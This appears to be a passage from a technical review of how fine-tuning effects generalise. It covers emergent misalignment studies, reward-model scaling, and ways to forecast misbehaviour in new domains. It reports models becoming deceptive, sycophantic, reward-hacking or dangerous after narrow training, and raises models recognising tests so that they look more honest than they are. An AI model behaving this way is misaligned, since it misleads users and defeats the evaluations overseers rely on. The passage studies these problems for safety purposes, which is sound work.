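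For 128 new prompts, each small reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. Picking from more responses helps at first and then starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the team recorded the highest true reward reached along the way. With $M$ comparisons, the gain over an average response closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}.$$

The returns from adding prompts diminish very quickly. By this formula, repeating the gain made between 2 and 1,000 prompts would take about 4 million prompts. That extrapolation is uncertain, since a curve in $\log M$ fits the smallest model almost as well and gives 500,000 instead. Either way, most of the gain comes from the first few hundred prompts.

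The researchers derive the shape from a simple model in which each response has a normally distributed reward. $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ responses, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a new prompt. The ceiling on the achievable gain is therefore roughly the largest of $2pM$ random draws, which grows like $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. Here $p$ is a crude measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. Because $p$ is inside the logarithm, cutting it from 1 to 0.01 with 300,000 comparisons lowers the ceiling by only about 19%. Poor carryover has a much larger effect in the coverage guarantee, where the mismatch $C$ multiplies the error. But the ceiling limits how good the chosen responses can be, rather than the error, so even when it is high, a reward model could score lies above true answers on one kind of prompt.

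The curve fitted well at all three sizes, but the researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each, so the good fit doesn't show whether larger reward models do better. The new prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, with coding tasks making up about a third of both. For the medical developer, the curve describes how much adding medical prompts helps with answering other medical questions. It doesn't show how many medical prompts it would take to judge code reports. Because the numbers of prompts and comparisons grew together, it also can't separate their effects.

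### How widely a bad lesson spreads

Much of the evidence on policies comes from studies of emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) took GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Comparing the two copies' ratings controls for any damage that fine-tuning on code would do whether or not the code was secure.

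Larger models showed a larger gap, with a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the gap. After training on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90, but some of the test questions also concerned people's safety, so the test was closer to the training data.

A correlation doesn't show how much the gap grows with model size. In the code experiment, the gap rose from near zero in the smallest models to 3.74 points in the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, or a little under 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters. But the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same number of parameters, had a gap of only 1.82 points, so about half of the apparent effect of size could come from DeepSeek's assistant training. Within the Qwen3 family, the gap rose from about zero at 4B parameters to 1.1 points at 235B, or 0.6 points per tenfold increase.

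Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice, on prompts outside each dataset's subject. A score of 0 means that fine-tuning changed nothing, and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. Two families appear at two sizes:

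| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Change per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 0.217 | 0.220 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.236 | 0.197 | −0.06 |

These slopes are tiny next to the differences between models. The 14B Ministral scored 0.565 and a 27B Qwen scored 0.001. (The Qwen result may be an artefact. The team trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, and in that model's unusual architecture they left much of the network untouched.)

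The two studies conflict less than it seems. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than about 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested none that large. But size may matter below that point too. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, an earlier study by Chua and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on bad medical advice and found misalignment rates of 0% to 9% at 8B and about 42% at 32B. Domingues and colleagues instead found a slight decline between the same two sizes. The studies used different data and questions, and either could explain the different results.

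Damage to the small models may explain part of the flat slope. Gemma 3 4B lost about 6 points on capability tests after fine-tuning, while the 12B version gained 1. A model that has lost factual knowledge will give more false answers, which the benchmark can count as hallucination. The average also masks opposite changes. From Gemma 3 4B to 12B, the shift towards sycophancy rose from 0.005 to 0.116, while the shift towards hallucination fell from 0.271 to 0.200.

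The slope may be steep because the large models were overtrained. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during the roughly 40 steps of fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 and was not yet measurably misaligned. A 30B Qwen base model became misaligned in one of its two runs, but only after step 32. At step 40, then, DeepSeek-V3.1 had received 32 steps of surplus training and the Qwen model very few. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default shrank the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 while keeping nearly all of the coding skill. That cut made more difference than a tenfold change in size did within the Qwen3 family.

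### Good traits, languages and tools

There is little evidence that alignment training carries over further in larger models. In the seven-rule experiment by Baines and colleagues, the two rules without demonstrations gained more in the largest model than in a smaller one, but this is only one comparison. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports training models on 49 values and measuring the effect on 66. The pattern of which values moved together was similar across base models and training methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. This suggests that the base model has only a modest effect on where a trait spreads. It doesn't show whether traits spread further in some models than in others, because the rank correlation would be the same if every effect in one model were twice as large.

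It is even harder to tell how model size affects safety across languages and formats. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested in 23 languages all have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues compared chat with tool use in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but each model came from a different family, and the results show no consistent trend with size.

Such comparisons are easy to misread, as a study of a different skill shows. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The table gives the advantage of a model ten times larger, in nats (a unit of log-probability).

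| Family | Familiar experiments, before | Familiar, after | New experiments, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

After fine-tuning, model size hardly mattered on familiar experiments, but larger models still did better on new ones. Their lead on the new experiments was slightly bigger before fine-tuning, so the training itself helped small models at least as much. A developer who finds that a large model is more honest about code than a small one after medical training would need to know how honest both were before to judge whether the training carried over better in the large model.

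### Whether size favours the intended lesson

Size could also affect which of two lessons a model takes from ambiguous data. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by showing a model 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user choosing between two AI assistants. For example, the user always picks an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that corrects past mistakes and writes informally. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that corrects mistakes. The examples fit a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formal writing equally well, but most people would think the moral value matters more than the tone.

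Nine models chose according to the deeper value 30% of the time on average, and all of them were below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate somewhat, but not to the level of chance.

The models here learned from examples in the prompt, not from training, and they were predicting someone else's choices. A model could fail this test and still have good values of its own. But the result is evidence against the hope that a more capable model will work out what the developer meant.

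The results for the forum-trained reward models are more hopeful. Early in training, these models were right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and on only 57% of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter one. They had learned to prefer longer answers. With more data they improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, and larger models depended less on length. The data contained many pairs for which the length rule was wrong, so a model could reduce its loss by finding a better rule. The examples about AI assistants contained no such counterexamples. Size may therefore help a model use evidence against a shallow rule without helping it guess the right rule when that evidence is missing. A good test would be to run Clymer and colleagues' probes, which set the instruction against a tempting shortcut, on models of different sizes from one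 recent family.

### What else changes with size

The models in these studies differ in more than their number of parameters. Larger ones have often learned from more text, which alone could change the outcome under the view that the pretrained model determines what is learned. Developers also give their models different assistant training, and results from the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 suggest that this can matter as much as size. Size itself is ambiguous, because the 235B Qwen3 model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token. By that count it is smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, which had a somewhat larger average gap in the insecure-code experiment. Comparisons between separate projects, such as the document experiments of Tice and colleagues and OpenAI, are even less reliable because the later training differs as well.

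Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence on how scale affects their results, so it is unclear whether training on advice would help much larger models as much as it helped Claude Sonnet 4.

Larger models are probably also better at recognising when they are being tested, which could make them look more honest than they are and exaggerate any benefit of size for good traits. This can't easily explain why the largest models looked worst after training on insecure code, since a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would have hidden the damage. If the medical developer finds that a larger model reports every failed test in an evaluation and a smaller one misses some, the larger model may be more honest, but it may also just be better at reading logs or at noticing that someone is checking.

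## Whether transfer can be predicted before deployment

If the medical developer finds out only after training that the model lies about code, fixing it means repeating part of the training. Predicting the problem beforehand would take less work. If overlap between prompts governs transfer, a measure of the distance between medical and coding prompts should make that prediction possible. The ratio $C$ in the coverage guarantee is such a measure, but nobody can calculate it for real prompts, and maps made from text embeddings leave out too much to replace it. Most of the alternatives use the model's own scores or activations.

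### Scores for unfamiliar input

The energy score needs only a reward model's output. It was developed for classifiers, which give an input one number for each class. If all the numbers are low, the input probably resembles none of the training examples. LeVine and colleagues tried a version for reward models that replaces the class numbers with the rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ for two responses to a prompt $x$. The score, $S = -\log(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)})$, is high when both rewards are low. Rewards of 3 and 1 give an $S$ of about −3.1, while rewards of −1 and −3 give about 0.9, which indicates a less familiar input.

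LeVine and colleagues measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher $S$ than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The energy score did poorly on translated prompts, at 63%, and reached only 77.1% even when the responses were translated too. If the threshold were set to let 95% of the English inputs through, as is usual in such tests, it would also let through 71.5% of the pairs with translated prompts.

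The analogy with classifiers is part of the problem, because a low reward can mean that the input is unfamiliar or that both answers are bad, which a reward model is supposed to detect. Unfamiliar input also doesn't always cause errors. The same reward model lost only two points of accuracy on the translated prompts, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would have raised many false alarms.

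Other scores use the network's internal representation $h$ of the input. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average representation of the training examples and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A step in a direction where the training examples vary little counts for more. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a relative version, which subtracts the distance from general text so that merely rare wording doesn't look like a new task. It recommends reading these scores as signs of familiarity, not of confidence in the answer.

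*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared DPO policies trained with different values of $\beta$. At higher values, the policies' responses were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but an ensemble of reward models was less certain about them. The paper suggests that this happened partly because the responses were less varied. A developer who used distance from the centre of the training data to decide when to trust the reward model would therefore have trusted it more on responses the ensemble was less certain about.

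### Activations before fine-tuning

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict behaviour itself. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to other questions on a scale from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

The forecast used only the activations that each test question produced before fine-tuning. The researchers measured how strong these were along 150 random directions and fitted a linear model that predicts a harmlessness score from the 150 numbers. On questions left out of the fit, this model explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the model explained none of the variation.

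This is only partly a forecast, because the linear model learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. A developer would have to do the fine-tuning and much of the testing before predicting anything. The calculation also doesn't use the training prompts, so it doesn't measure how far a question is from them. It identifies questions on which the model easily goes wrong, perhaps because they invite harmful answers after almost any bad training.

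In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues did compare training and test prompts. They found the 128 directions in which the training prompts' activations varied most before fine-tuning, then measured each test prompt's overlap, meaning how much of its activation lay in those directions. After fine-tuning, they recorded how each prompt's activations had shifted and tested how well they could reconstruct a test prompt's shift from the main directions of the training prompts' shifts. Test prompts with more overlap tended to shift more like the training prompts. The table shows how much of the variation in this similarity the overlap explained, with 128 random directions as a control.

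| Where they measured | Directions from training prompts | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 32 of 64, last token of the prompt | 83.9% | 3.4% |
| Layer 64, last token | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Layer 32, average over all tokens | 24.6% | 9.0% |
| Layer 64, average over all tokens | 17.7% | 1.0% |

The top row is the most encouraging result for measuring distance between prompts. The control makes it hard to dismiss, and a developer can compute the overlap before any training. But the overlap predicts a change in activations, which may not change the answer, and it works well at only one of the four places. The experiments covered one model family and only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights.

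Transfer may depend heavily on the fine-tuning method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Drake and Eberstadt's finding that low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code pushed a 32-billion-parameter model towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Both runs used the same prompts, so no measure of distance between prompts could have predicted the difference.

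*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that, across several fine-tuned models, activations shifted about three to five times as much on prompts from the training domain as on neutral ones. This gives a rough idea of how quickly the effect of training falls off, and the coverage view predicts such a drop. But activations still shifted on neutral prompts, and nobody knows how large a shift must be to change a model's answer.

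### Simulating the training

Another approach imitates the effect of the training data instead of measuring the test prompts' distance from it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the training examples through the model before training it on them, and averaged the activations at the last token. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and used its answers as the forecast.

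The training data looked harmless but carried a hidden preference, for example for pandas. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o detected it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the favoured thing when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
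| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method got the direction right in three cases and the size right in two. It missed New York completely, and a developer who saw its 22% forecast for Reagan would not have expected the actual 98%. It correctly forecast that each of four datasets would make the model's answers less safe, but it picked the wrong one as the most damaging. The researchers also report the best result over a range of multiples. If "best" means closest to the actual outcome, a developer who doesn't yet know that outcome can't choose the same way.

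The forecasts took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of the training they replaced. This makes the method a reasonable way to look for unwanted side effects of training on a dataset, as long as nobody treats a forecast that finds none as proof that the dataset is safe.

### Distance from the default persona

Developers often put the same text, such as a system prompt, before every training example. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, call this text a prefix and ask whether the learned behaviour stays tied to it. They define the narrowness of the training as

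$$\Delta = B(\text{training prefix}) - \text{average of } B(\text{other prefixes}),$$

where $B$ is how often the model shows the behaviour. When they trained Qwen3-4B to reward-hack under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 69.0% of tests under that prefix and 69.5% under others, so the narrowness was −0.5 points. Mentions of goblins, trained under the same prefix, occurred 56.0% and 39.4% of the time, for a narrowness of 16.6. (A low value means wide spread only if the model learned the behaviour at all.)

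Their theory is that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prefix, and local personas for particular prefixes. Training under a prefix that evokes something close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prefixes. Training under a distant prefix mostly changes that prefix's local persona.

To measure how far each prefix is from the default, which has no added system prompt, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prefix and averaged the activations at the last input token. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between a prefix's average and the default's, averaged over a band of middle layers. They then trained two models on four behaviours under 15 prefixes each, for a total of 120 runs. The further a prefix was from the default before training, the more narrowly the trained behaviour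 generalised. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second.

They also changed the distance deliberately. Before teaching a behaviour under a prefix, they trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under that prefix as it would by default. This cut the narrowness of reward hacking from 18.5 to −0.1 points under a "playful mentor" prefix, and from 34.6 to 2.0 points under a prefix about a competitive person. Narrowness fell in all nine conditions. The next table gives more detail for the playful mentor prefix.

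| Training before the behaviour | Distance from default | Reward hacking | Sycophancy | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 18.5 | 26.0 | 61.9 |
| Mentor made to respond like the default | 0.0014 | −0.1 | 5.6 | 51.3 |
| Mentor made to respond like the competitor | 0.0137 | 11.6 | 13.3 | 55.0 |
| Control: two other personas matched to each other | 0.0211 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 62.4 |

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers chose which prefixes to move. But distance alone doesn't determine how far a behaviour spreads. After the mentor had moved almost all the way to the default, reward hacking spread completely but goblins hardly spread. The control barely changed the distance, yet narrowness rose by 7.5 points for reward hacking and fell by 9.1 for sycophancy, so differences of that size may be noise. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can rank training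 contexts but is not a calibrated estimate of how far a behaviour will spread.

If every honesty example in the medical developer's training data begins with a system prompt describing a hospital's medication adviser, the model may learn to be honest only in that role. Nobody has tested whether this happens with honesty, though, or with contexts that build up over a long session with tools.

### From the rate in one domain to the rate in another

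The most accurate forecasts so far don't use distance. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* predicts how often a model misbehaves in a new domain from how often it misbehaves in the training domain, measured after the fine-tuning:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the training domain would do so 31% of the time in the new domain, and a model with a 90% rate in training would have a 61% rate in the new domain.

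The researchers tested unsafe advice and sycophancy. For example, they trained models on unsafe medical or extreme-sports advice and tested them on cooking, home repairs, cybersecurity and social advice. Each pair of domains needs its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which they fitted on four models and then used to predict the results for a fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, and it rose to about 11 points when they left a whole model family out of the fitting.

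Much of this success may come from the wide range of learning rates used in training, from one hundred-millionth to one hundredth. Some of the resulting models learned almost nothing and others learned the behaviour thoroughly, so almost any two measures of misbehaviour would rise together across that range.

The forecasts fail in some informative places:

- In 7 of 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than a constant guess at the left-out model's own average would have done. The worst case was Olmo 3 7B, trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the new rates varied little and the typical error was 14.3 points.
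- Olmo also spread unsafe advice from sports to medicine much less steeply than the others (a slope of 0.16, against 0.39 to 0.66), so the base model can matter after all.
- Training only the last three layers gave a shallower line for unsafe advice than training the whole model, so a line fitted on one method can mislead about the other. Low-rank fine-tuning and weight decay, a common way to limit overfitting, made little difference.
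- The rates depend on the judge. On the same 547,156 responses about medicine and home repairs, the main evaluation called 25.4% unsafe, while the stricter definition from the original work on emergent misalignment called only 4.3% misaligned. The straight line appeared under both, but the values of $p$ did not match.

The study's domains all involve giving advice, and misalignment spreads more easily between topics than between tasks. The study does not test transfer from medical answers to reports written after forty tool calls.

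### What a developer could do today

A prediction error of 10 percentage points is tolerable for a behaviour that occurs half the time, but a prediction that imprecise can't show that fewer than 1% of code reports are false. None of these tools can therefore replace a test on code, though they can help the developer decide what to test and train on.

The overlap measure takes little enough compute to run on thousands of coding prompts. The developer could sort them by how little their activations share with those of the medical prompts, and write tests for the least similar first. If the model does badly on those tests, the developer would know which prompts need new demonstrations. The persona distance could help the developer choose system prompts by identifying those so far from the default that the effects of training under them may not carry over to other prompts. If the developer expects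 to retrain often, it would be worth training several small models to different levels of honesty, testing each on medicine and code, and fitting a line that predicts the code score from the medical score. This requires code tests at the start, but afterwards a medical score would give early warning of a problem with code.

A developer's tests need prompts that resemble the training data as well as unfamiliar ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the prompt came from a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. This model would have passed a test made only of prompts far from its training data. The code tests should therefore include some prompts that resemble whatever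 part of the training might have gone wrong, such as the environments where the model learned to pass tests.

### Why a test stops measuring transfer

A score on test prompts is evidence of transfer only if those prompts did not influence training. Training on them, or on near-copies like those Anthropic made of its honeypots, breaks this condition. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Most of their experiments used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models couldn't have read about the test, but newer models might have.

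Even if a model never trains on the test prompts, they can influence its training through the developer's choices, much as if they had been in the training set. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions with different data, runs each on the same 300 code tasks, and keeps the one with the fewest false reports. If all 20 actually give false reports 5% of the time, chance alone will make the best one's rate look a little under 3%. Testing that version on fresh tasks of the same kind would correct this error. But the developer may also keep data that fixes only the kinds of false report in the test, and fresh tasks of the same kind wouldn't show that other kinds are as common as before.

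Some reuse of a test set is unavoidable, since Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of a dataset as one of the most important parts of their work. The developer can use one set of code reports to choose among variants and hold back a second set, with different repositories, tools and reasons to lie, until training is finished. If the model fails on the second set and the developer trains it again to fix the failure, the next measurement needs a new set.
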